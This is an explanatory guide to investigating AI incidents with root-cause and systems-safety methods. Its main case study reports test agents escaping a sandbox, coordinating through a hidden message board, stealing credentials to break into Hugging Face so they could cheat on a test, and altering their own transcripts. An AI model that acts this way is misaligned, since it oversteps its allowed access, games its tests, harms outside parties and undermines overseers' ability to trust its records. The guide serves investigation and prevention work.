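# How to investigate AI incidents with root-cause and systems-safety methods

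## What an AI incident investigation has to explain

An AI incident investigation is an inquiry into why an AI system caused harm, or nearly did, and how to prevent a recurrence. The investigator is usually the developer, which trains and supplies the model, or the deployer, which uses the model in its own product or work. European Union law makes nearly the same distinction, but under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company that sells someone else's system under its own name also counts as a "provider". Investigators take most of their methods from older fields such as aviation, medicine and nuclear power, where engineers and psychologists have argued for decades about what it means for something to cause an accident. This matters because people tend to fix whatever an investigation names as the cause.

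### What counts as an incident

In the usual narrow sense, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some definitions of "incident" include near misses, and official definitions differ in how severe the harm must be.

A break-in in July 2026 shows why the wording matters. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing agents (models that use tools to act over many steps) in an environment that should have been sealed off. The agents reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), OpenAI said the agents were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test. Press accounts describe harm to a company's systems but no physical injuries.

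*Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definitions other authorities borrow, defines an AI incident as an event that directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human or other protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition sets no minimum severity. The break-in was therefore an incident if it harmed property or breached a protected right. If intrusion alone does not count as harm, it was an "AI hazard", the OECD's term for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

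The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The break-in fits this definition poorly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts property damage as serious when the property can no longer serve its purpose, and limits the fundamental-rights clause to significant interference on a large scale. But that guidance concerns high-risk systems. General-purpose models have a separate reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists serious cybersecurity breaches among its categories, so whether the break-in qualifies may depend on which reporting duty a lawyer starts from.

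*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Under the statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. An unsupervised cyberattack qualifies only if it causes catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than a billion dollars in damage. The one clause that requires no injury or damage covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

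Suppose someone had stopped the agents just before they reached Hugging Face. The OECD would call the event a hazard, the EU's definition would exclude it, and California would require a report only under the deception clause. An organisation that investigates only what it must report will miss most of the lessons it could learn without serious harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring for "potential serious incidents" while models are still in training or under evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

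### Preventing recurrence and assigning liability

After an incident, an engineer wants to know what to change so that it does not happen again, while a court, an insurer or an injured customer wants to know who is responsible. Sidhu and colleagues treat prevention as the main goal of incident analysis, and civil aviation has long kept its safety investigations formally separate from questions of blame.

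What counts as a sufficient explanation depends on the purpose of the investigation. Under the European Commission's draft, a malfunction is a cause if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. This applies even when the harm comes through a person's actions, as when a physician relies on a misread scan and treats the patient wrongly. The test works well for deciding whether the AI system was a cause, but it doesn't help in choosing among the other causes, which might include the physician's workload, the hospital's purchasing decision and the absence of a second reader. When the purpose is prevention, choosing among those causes is most of the investigator's work.

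Legislators have weighed these purposes differently. Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident by a deadline, investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. California's statute requires the reporting form to ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use of the model was involved, but does not require it to ask for the cause.

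### Proximate cause, contributing factor, root cause

A café sold a slice of cake labelled nut-free to a customer with a nut allergy, and she ended up in hospital. The proximate cause is the event or failure immediately before the harm. Here it was the sale, when an assistant read the label and handed over a slice with ground almonds in it. (Lawyers use "proximate cause" differently, for a cause close enough to the harm to carry liability.) A contributing factor is a condition that made the harm more likely or worse but wasn't sufficient to cause it. The lunchtime queue was one, because it left the assistant no time to ask the kitchen.

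A root cause is a cause whose removal would prevent the incident from happening again. The café had changed its baker the week before, and nobody had the job of checking labels when a recipe changes. If the café dismissed the assistant, the next one would read out the same label. Giving somebody the job of checking would prevent that, and would also protect the café if the baker later switched to a different milk.

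*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies this kind of sorting to AI. It places "cognitive errors", such as an agent misunderstanding a request, closest to the harm. Contextual factors, such as the tools and information the agent had, and system factors, such as training data and the developer's standing instructions, contribute to those errors. If an agent reads a web page with hostile instructions planted in it and sends a user's private data to a stranger, the page is a contextual factor and weak screening of inputs is a system factor. One party can block the page while another improves the screening.

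### Two pictures of causation

The oldest way to diagram an accident is as a chain of events: the recipe changed, the label stayed the same, the assistant relied on the label, and the customer fell ill. If the harm required several conditions at once, the chain branches into a tree. Here the harm required almonds in the cake, a wrong label and an allergic customer. Removing any one of these would have prevented it.

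The British psychologist James Reason refined this picture in the 1990s. In his model, nicknamed the "Swiss cheese model", an organisation's defences are layers with holes in them, and harm happens when the holes line up. Some holes are slips by people on the spot. Others are latent conditions that managers or designers left behind long before. The model explains how a café could have a bad labelling routine for years without harming anyone, because until now the baker, the label and the customer's own questions had never all failed on the same day.

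People often miscalculate the chance that several layers of defence will all fail together. If three defences each fail one time in a hundred, and fail independently, all three fail together once in a million. If the same lunchtime rush weakens all three, the true figure may be closer to one in a hundred. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes organisations multiplying small failure probabilities in this way and then ignoring the result because it is small. The paper also classes the Swiss cheese model as an older model that assumes random failure. That seems harsh on Reason, whose latent conditions come from decisions rather than chance, but it is a fair criticism of how people use his diagram.

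The competing view starts from accidents in which no part of the system failed. Suppose the new baker did write "almonds" on the delivery note, as agreed. The note went to the bookkeeper, as usual. The kitchen put the cake on its usual tray, and the assistant read the label on the tray. Everyone did their job, but the shop had no process for passing the information about almonds to the counter.

Three researchers did much to develop this view. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, traced accidents through every level from government down to the shop floor, and argued that pressure on costs and workload pushes ordinary work towards the edge of what is safe. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats safety as a control problem, in which harm follows when the people and devices meant to keep a system within bounds lack the right commands or feedback. Her investigation method, CAST, is based on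 this idea. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, starts from the small adjustments people make to get their daily work done, and explains accidents by how these occasionally combine.

An investigator's view of how accidents happen affects what the investigation finds. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman showed at the hearings that a rubber seal failed in the cold. An investigation that traces a chain of events can stop there and recommend a better seal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why people at NASA and its contractors had known of the danger and flown anyway, and found that the organisation had slowly come to treat warning signs as normal. Kroll and colleagues compare this with an AI case, in which a model that allocated extra care to patients used past spending to measure how ill they were. Because Black patients in the United States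 spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, this choice of measure led the model to underrate their needs, even though no component failed its specification and the developers had been explicitly worried about bias.

Kroll and colleagues conclude that AI developers rely too much on benchmark scores and filters, which are properties of components. Their evidence is a selection of famous disasters, analysed afterwards by scholars looking for organisational causes. These cases give good reason to believe that such causes exist and matter, but they cannot show that systems-based investigations prevent more accidents than simpler ones.

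### Hindsight, and where to stop

Investigators risk hindsight bias, the habit of judging past decisions by an outcome that the people making them could not have known. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told an ending rated it as having been more likely all along. Similarly, an investigator who knows which log line preceded the harm will find it obvious, even though it was one of thousands to the engineer on duty. To counter this bias, Kroll and colleagues propose a working assumption that the people involved acted in good faith and judged as well as they could with the information they had.

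Investigators also have to decide where to stop looking for causes, which is known as the stop-rule problem. Nobody at the café had the job of checking labels because the owner had dropped the Monday stock check. She dropped it because the rent had gone up and she needed to save on wages. Every causal chain can be followed further, and the facts don't determine where to stop. Rasmussen observed that analysts tend to stop when they run out of information, reach something familiar that sounds like an explanation, or reach something they know how to fix.

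Where an investigation stops determines who is expected to fix the problem. Kroll and colleagues recall that the American car industry long blamed crashes on reckless driving, which left the remedy to drivers and the police. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) traced the same crashes to the design of the cars. Today a developer may be tempted to stop at the user's odd request, and a deployer to stop at the model. Every analysis has to stop somewhere, so it is more honest to record where it stopped and why, and to be suspicious when the last cause identified is the responsibility of someone outside the investigation.

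### What is different about AI systems

Methods made for machines and their human operators were designed on the assumption, among others, that repeating the same conditions will reproduce a fault, which is not always true of AI systems. A language model usually draws each piece of text at random from a weighted list, so the same request can produce a harmless answer nine times and a harmful one the tenth. Failing to reproduce a fault therefore proves little. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, an investigator who repeats the situation 100 times still has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.99^100). It takes about 300 repeats without a fault to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent.

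Developers also train a model's behaviour rather than write it, so there may be no faulty line to find. Ezell and colleagues describe two contrasting cases from 2025. In May, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes in plain words, so somebody could read the offending text and delete it. In April, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o and found that it now flattered users excessively. The company could offer only the hypothesis that several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. If so, the cause was an interaction inside the model, with no single broken part.

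Many deployers use the same model, so a flaw from training can cause the same kind of incident at unrelated businesses, each of which sees only one odd case. The developer may be able to see the pattern but not the injured customer. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organisation sees all the signals, and they leave open whether harm spread over many deployments should count as one incident or many. The answer affects the findings as well as the statistics, because an investigator with only one case will look for local causes and probably find some.

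Finally, a system may produce more records than people can read. The alerts alone can overwhelm the staff who check them, and automated classifiers do much of the reading, though they can miss certain kinds of problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Even a large set of records may omit what investigators need. Ezell and colleagues observe that public incident databases usually lack an agent's written reasoning, which developers regard as sensitive and which may be the best clue to why it acted.

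Few methods exist so far for explaining AI incidents. In a 2026 review, Sidhu and colleagues call incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety. For analyzing single incidents, they cite a 2024 demonstration in which Simon Mylius built trees of causes, using language models to suggest candidate causes from incident reports. They also cite a framework by Ezell and colleagues for generating hypotheses and listing the records needed to test them. Regulators have mostly asked for analyses without describing how to do them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, the draft EU code of practice for general-purpose models called for root-cause analysis of serious incidents, but the EU had not yet explained how to carry one out or what information to use.

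## Setting the scope, preserving the evidence and building the timeline

Before looking for causes, an investigator picks a case, writes down the questions, secures the records, looks for related events and works out what happened when. In practice these steps overlap. The investigator often has to secure the records before the questions are settled, because records can disappear in the meantime.

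### Sorting the cases

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behaviour. Mills relied on unnamed sources, and the figure combines very different kinds of cases. Some come from tests in which a developer deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. In others, the model tried to get around a control and failed. The sources knew of no real-world harm from most of the cases.

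No company can fully investigate each of these, but grouping them reduces the number of inquiries. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which a model broke into real systems, but counts them as three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company.

The investigator then ranks the remaining cases by severity and by how much can be learned from them. Severity covers the harm done and the harm that could easily have followed. There is a lot to learn from a case if the behaviour is new or if many other systems share the weakness behind it, provided that enough records survive to explain it.

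The two rankings can differ. In May 2026, an OpenAI agent that lacked a file left a note on an internal server asking other agents to upload it. The note did no damage, so it would rank near the bottom by harm. But OpenAI ran each agent in its own isolated environment, and many of those environments shared the server, so spending a few hours on this case might have been worthwhile. Two months later, agents used similar notes to coordinate the break-in at Hugging Face. The note is easy to pick out in hindsight, but anyone sorting cases in May would have seen it among many other oddities.

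In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes a framework, still in development, that would escalate cases by type of behaviour, without waiting for harm. Triggers include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Each severity level will have a set response, and a related protocol will specify who may pause a run or isolate a system. As described, the framework would have caught the May note. But it has no track record yet, and if its triggers fire thousands of times, somebody will still have to rank the results.

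### Writing the terms of reference

Terms of reference are a short written statement of the questions, period, systems and records that an investigation covers. They keep investigators within that scope and let readers see what the investigators did not examine.

A published example comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the Hugging Face break-in. They agreed on seven questions:

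- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, in order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July. It also controlled METR's access and could redact non-public information. It chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the server that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded.

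Each limit is defensible for such a short inquiry, but together they prevented METR from examining most of the possible contributing factors. METR could describe the agents' conduct in great detail, but it could not establish whether a decision made in May had mattered. It is open about this, and that openness is much of the value of having written terms.

The terms should also include a procedure for changing them. METR had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After METR reported gaps in the records, OpenAI invited it back twice, and METR substantially revised its findings both times.

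### Freezing the evidence

Evidence about an AI system perishes quickly. Developers replace models and edit prompts, logging systems delete old entries, and engineers who are trying to stop the damage wipe machines. The investigator therefore needs copies of:

- the exact model version and its settings, for repeating the situation later
- the system prompt, the task instructions, and the agent's tools and permissions
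- the configuration of the environment, which may not match what the prompt says
- transcripts, network logs and monitoring alerts
- staff messages, tickets and on-call notes

Configuration mattered in Anthropic's three incidents. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Staff messages matter because an investigator can't learn from a model's logs what an engineer had read by a given time.

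Containing an incident can conflict with preserving the evidence. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day it switched to a fresh server. OpenAI told METR that the switch had erased every message on the agents' old board. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch and no messages sent between 26 June and 6 July, so anyone studying that period would depend on the preserved storage. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. This was sensible containment, but it prevented METR from questioning the model. Keeping a copy that investigators could run in a sealed environment would have served both purposes.

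The timing of the copy also matters. OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed the messages but can't rule it out.

Recording the time of every action from the start can save investigators a lot of work later. The transcripts METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated these from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, it hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each one from the known times around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of estimates fell within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions as a check.

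### Searching for related events

The incident that starts an investigation is the first one somebody noticed, but there may have been earlier ones. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar incidents on 23 July. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and found the three incidents on 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

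The search missed a fourth incident. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) explained that the AI agents it had relied on for the search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering material for METR. It contained a January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had previously dated the earliest incidents to April, so the discovery moved the earliest known incident back three months and added another model to those involved.

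This kind of error happens before anyone judges a transcript, so an investigator can read every transcript in a set correctly and still miss what lies outside it. Anthropic responded by widening the set to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

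That result is somewhat reassuring. Random sampling could not have replaced the search, because a random sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 4 per cent chance of containing any of the six bad runs among the 141,006. Checking that a search finds the known cases is a better test, but with only four cases, a search that catches half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen. The four also came from exercises built by the same outside partner, so they are weak evidence of how the search performs on other kinds of incident. Investigators could plant artificial cases of several kinds and count how many the search finds.

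METR checked for completeness differently, by comparing two sets of records. OpenAI had given it about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, it found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

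OpenAI then used a simpler rule, selecting the transcripts from the test that contained the board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300. METR repeated its check, traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them, and believed it had found the source of six more. The original selection was based on what investigators already knew about the attack, so it left out most of the agents that took part.

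### Reading more than people can read

Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, so one transcript could be longer than a shelf of novels. METR had AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

The agents went through the whole set twelve times, looking for a different behaviour each time, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. They flagged passages and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, then wrote conclusions. The analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and the three researchers could check only part of it.

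The AI readers made mistakes that METR didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI readers were also too trusting. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI reader did not explicitly call this deceptive. A second AI reader, which METR asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had slanted its analysis.

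Anthropic found a similar problem when it tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. The monitors would have missed the incident that most worried Anthropic, because they also accepted the model's claims that its surroundings were simulated.

METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its AI readers made, but says it could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI readers. In practice, then, investigators of large incidents need AI readers, and can only choose how well to check their work.

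People can check the AI reader's work by reading a sample of passages themselves. The sample has to include random passages as well as flagged ones, because reading only flagged passages would reveal false alarms but not what the AI reader missed.

A second classifier can find some of what the first missed. In a list of corrections to Claude Opus 4.6's published test scores, Anthropic (2026) twice reports that an improved system for detecting cheating had flagged three additional cases. These barely changed the scores (from 53.1 to 53.0 per cent on one test), but in an investigation each missed case could be a missed incident. METR's experience suggests that a second classifier built on the same model may miss the same things as the first. Using a different model, or showing the second classifier the agent's actions without its reasoning, would probably help more.

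Some agents had altered parts of their own transcripts, so investigators need to corroborate those transcripts with evidence that the agents could not reach. The strongest check is a record from an independent system. For example, investigators can use Hugging Face's own logs to check when the agents lost access to its systems.

### Building the timeline

A useful timeline guards against hindsight bias by separating what happened from what people knew at the time.

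Each entry also needs a source, because accounts differ. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates the company's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July. OpenAI's later technical report gives 17 July. An investigator should keep both dates until a message or call log confirms which is correct.

The table below is based on OpenAI's technical report, but the 11 June entry comes from Willison and some details of the July attack come from METR. The server in the table supplied software packages to agents. ExploitGym tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws.

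| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own, which creates a message board. | No staff, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| 26 May | Agents get through the server to the internet. | Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access. | OpenAI reports no decision. |
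| 11 June | OpenAI starts training a "highly persistent" research model that has access to the server. | The staff running the training know of it. Whether they know of the board is unclear. | Training goes ahead. |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the server. | No staff, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning of the internal network. | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find that agents are using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
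| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic knocks out the server, and a monitoring alert follows. | Responders find signs of an administrator-level takeover. The leaders of incident response are unaware of the board and of what it means. | OpenAI takes the server offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI starts a rebuilt server and blocks the known flaw. | OpenAI's responders and the maker of the server software, which OpenAI informs | Hacking tests resume on 7 July. |
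| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again, start a new board and share Hugging Face users' credentials that they found online. | No staff, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the break-in at Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detects an intrusion. OpenAI does not know that its agents are involved. | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. | OpenAI learns of it from the announcement. | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. |
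| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity connected with the server. | Responders trace it to ExploitGym but see no link to Hugging Face. | OpenAI begins stopping the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face has already replaced two of them because of the break-in. | Both companies realise that they are probably investigating the same incident. | OpenAI blocks the test entirely and discloses the incident the next day. |

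The third column lists teams and roles because writing "OpenAI knew" would be misleading. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but the leaders of incident response were still unaware of it more than a week later. An analysis of the whole organisation would examine why the information did not reach them.

The column also helps investigators avoid easy verdicts. The alert on 27 June came from a test in which agents were supposed to attack things, so the on-call staff may have seen little reason for alarm. But the evidence of what they knew comes from OpenAI's own account, and METR's terms did not allow it to check how the company handled the incident.

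### Choosing when the timeline starts

If the timeline starts on 7 July, when the tests resumed, the cause appears to be an unknown flaw in the server combined with a badly designed test. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it uses in public products. The obvious remedies are to patch the server, isolate the agents properly and repair the test.

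If the timeline starts in May, those remedies look incomplete. The agent that wrote the first note needed a protein database file. A few days earlier, another agent had tried to break through the server because its spreadsheet task depended on links it couldn't open. Neither task involved hacking, so repairing ExploitGym would not have removed the behaviour. On 8 July, two days after OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaw, agents created the new board. OpenAI reports that these agents had been trained while the old board and the route to the internet were open. Investigators would therefore turn to how OpenAI trained the model and what its staff did with the warnings in May and June.

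The order of events doesn't prove that the training caused the later behaviour. Proving that would take experiments on the model. OpenAI also says it has no evidence connecting the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May with the July break-in. But the longer timeline adds training and the earlier warnings to the list of possible causes.

OpenAI's list of key events begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to the server, so May is not a natural starting point either. A reasonable rule is to start the timeline at the earliest known event that involved the same behaviour or route, and to record why. By that rule, the period OpenAI set for METR began at least six weeks too late.

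## Tracing causes with five whys, fishbone diagrams and fault trees

Once investigators have a timeline, they often use linear methods, which trace chains or trees of causes. Three of these are common in root-cause analysis. Five whys follows a single chain, a fishbone diagram collects many possible causes, and a fault tree shows which combinations of causes are enough to produce the harm.

### Five whys

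The five whys method comes from the car maker Toyota. An investigator writes down the problem, asks why it happened, then asks why that happened, and continues until the answer is something the organisation can change. Five is a rule of thumb. Each answer has to explain the one before it. Lean Blog's *The 5 Whys Only Work When They’re Sequential, Not Scattershot* (2009) says that many people instead ask five loosely related questions.

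A popular teaching example shows how convincing an unchecked chain of whys can be, even when much of it is wrong. In the story, the Washington Monument was decaying because staff used harsh chemicals to clean off pigeon droppings. The pigeons came for the spiders, the spiders came for the midges, and the midges came because the monument was the first to light up at night. The remedy was to turn the lights on an hour later. Card (2016), in *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, reports that the building was the Lincoln Memorial, the damage came from water, and pigeons had nothing to do with it. The walls needed washing because dazzled midges were flying into them. Delaying the lights cut the number of midges by about 85 per cent, but visitors who had come to take photographs complained every day, and the lights went back on.

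Each link therefore needs records showing that both events happened and evidence that one led to the other, ideally from a trial in which removing the cause also removes the effect. *Applying the Toyota production system*, a paper about getting surgical patients to the operating room faster, recommends reading the finished chain forwards to check whether it leads to the problem.

Reading the chain forwards can expose a missing branch. In the café case, the owner dropped the Monday stock check, so nobody checked the labels, so the assistant sold a mislabelled slice. This chain has a gap, because an unchecked label can stay accurate for years. The label became wrong only when the café changed its baker. The harm required both the missed check and the change of baker, but a single chain can include only one of them.

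A chain can also be accurate but stop too early. Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?* describes a software company that had to explain to a customer why requests were hanging. A supporting service had run out of capacity because its processes were stuck in endless loops. Corrupt data caused the loops, and a clash between two settings had corrupted the data. The company named the second setting as the root cause, promised to forbid the combination, and guaranteed that the problem would not recur. It didn't ask why its software had allowed the combination, or why one stuck service could hang everything else.

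### Fishbone diagrams

A fishbone diagram, also called an Ishikawa diagram after the Japanese engineer Kaoru Ishikawa, puts the incident at the head of a fish and groups of possible causes along its bones. *Improving Fidelity of Translation of the Stepping On Falls Prevention Program*, a study of a course for older people, describes a procedure in which the team first chooses the categories, then asks "why" repeatedly within each one and adds the answers as smaller bones. For an AI incident, the categories might be the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, the servers, the monitoring and the staff procedures.

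A fishbone diagram helps keep a team from settling on the first plausible cause, but it doesn't show how causes combine. *Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, a review of how vets can learn from adverse events, points out that a cause's position on the diagram doesn't indicate its importance, so a cause on a small side bone may matter most.

Every cause on a fishbone diagram is a guess until somebody checks it. A sensible team marks each one as confirmed, ruled out or open, and notes the record that supports the marking. The choice of categories also matters, because a team is unlikely to list management causes if the diagram has no bone for management.

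### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a precisely worded harm, the "top event", and works down through the events that could produce it. The analyst joins these events with AND gates, where all the events below must happen, or OR gates, where any one of them is enough. The analyst continues down to basic events, which are specific enough to be checked or assigned a probability.

Suppose a company has an AI agent write emails to customers. An automatic filter checks each email for other people's private data, and then an employee approves it. The top event is "a customer receives somebody else's private data". Three events meet at an AND gate: the agent includes the data, the filter passes the email, and the employee approves it. Two possible causes of the filter's failure meet at an OR gate: the filter misjudges the text, or the record holding the data lacks its "private" label. The employee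 relies on the same label, so he can approve the email either through his own mistake or because the label is missing.

The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that produce the top event. This tree has two:

- the agent includes the data, the filter misjudges the text, and the employee makes a mistake
- the agent includes the data, and the label is missing

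The company believed it had two safeguards, but a single missing label defeats both.

Suppose, for illustration, that each safeguard misses 1 bad email in 100. If they fail independently, both miss the same email 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). Now suppose that missing labels cause 10 per cent of each safeguard's failures. Missing labels then defeat both safeguards at a rate of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The remaining failures occur at a rate of 0.009 per safeguard and coincide at a rate of 0.009² = 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, or roughly 1 in 925, nearly eleven times the rate under independence.

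Engineers call this common-cause failure. Even if missing labels caused only 1 per cent of each safeguard's failures, the joint rate would nearly double. Reducing the shared cause can also help more than reducing all the others. In the 10 per cent case, halving the number of missing labels would lower the joint rate by about 46 per cent, while halving all the other failures of both safeguards would lower it by about 6 per cent.

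After an incident, an investigator can use the same tree without any probabilities, by crossing out the cut sets that the records contradict. If the label was present, the investigator can rule out the shared cause and has to explain two separate failures. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) formalizes this use. It shows how to derive causes of a failure that has already happened from minimal cut sets, which are normally used to identify what can go wrong. It uses a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that handles cases in which two causes were each sufficient. In those cases, the simpler test of whether the harm would have occurred without the cause would identify neither.

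The gates in a fault tree need evidence as much as the events do. University of York's *Why was FLAGPT making errors* explains that a wrong AND gate can make people believe in a backup that doesn't exist, while a wrong OR gate can make a system look much more fragile than it is. FLAGPT is a chatbot that drafts fault trees. Its trees eventually work if a safety professional corrects them. A person would produce better trees but take three to seven times as long.

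Mylius (2024) used language models to analyse AI incident reports in *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, a method that could pool likely causes across many past incidents. But his trial was a four-week course project, and he adds the condition that users take the method's shortcomings into account. The larger problem is that a model that reads only a short public report can suggest what might have happened but cannot supply the logs needed to confirm it. It is probably safer to divide the work as in *Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026), where the model suggests further causes and a human analyst stays in charge of the tree.

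### A worked case: Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and did not investigate until late August, when the complaints persisted. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traces the decline to three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

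| Fault | Start | Known extent | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing: some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Anthropic began releasing corrected routing on 4 September |
| Corruption: misconfigured servers sometimes chose tokens that did not belong | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share published | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
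| Compiler: the most likely next token sometimes dropped out of consideration | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; no share published | Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

The shares are for Anthropic's own service. The routing fault affected 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud platform at its peak, and always less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

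The faults were hard to separate because they overlapped in time and produced different symptoms on different hardware. The routing fault also affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some people got a string of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped, but nobody immediately connected them with the change.

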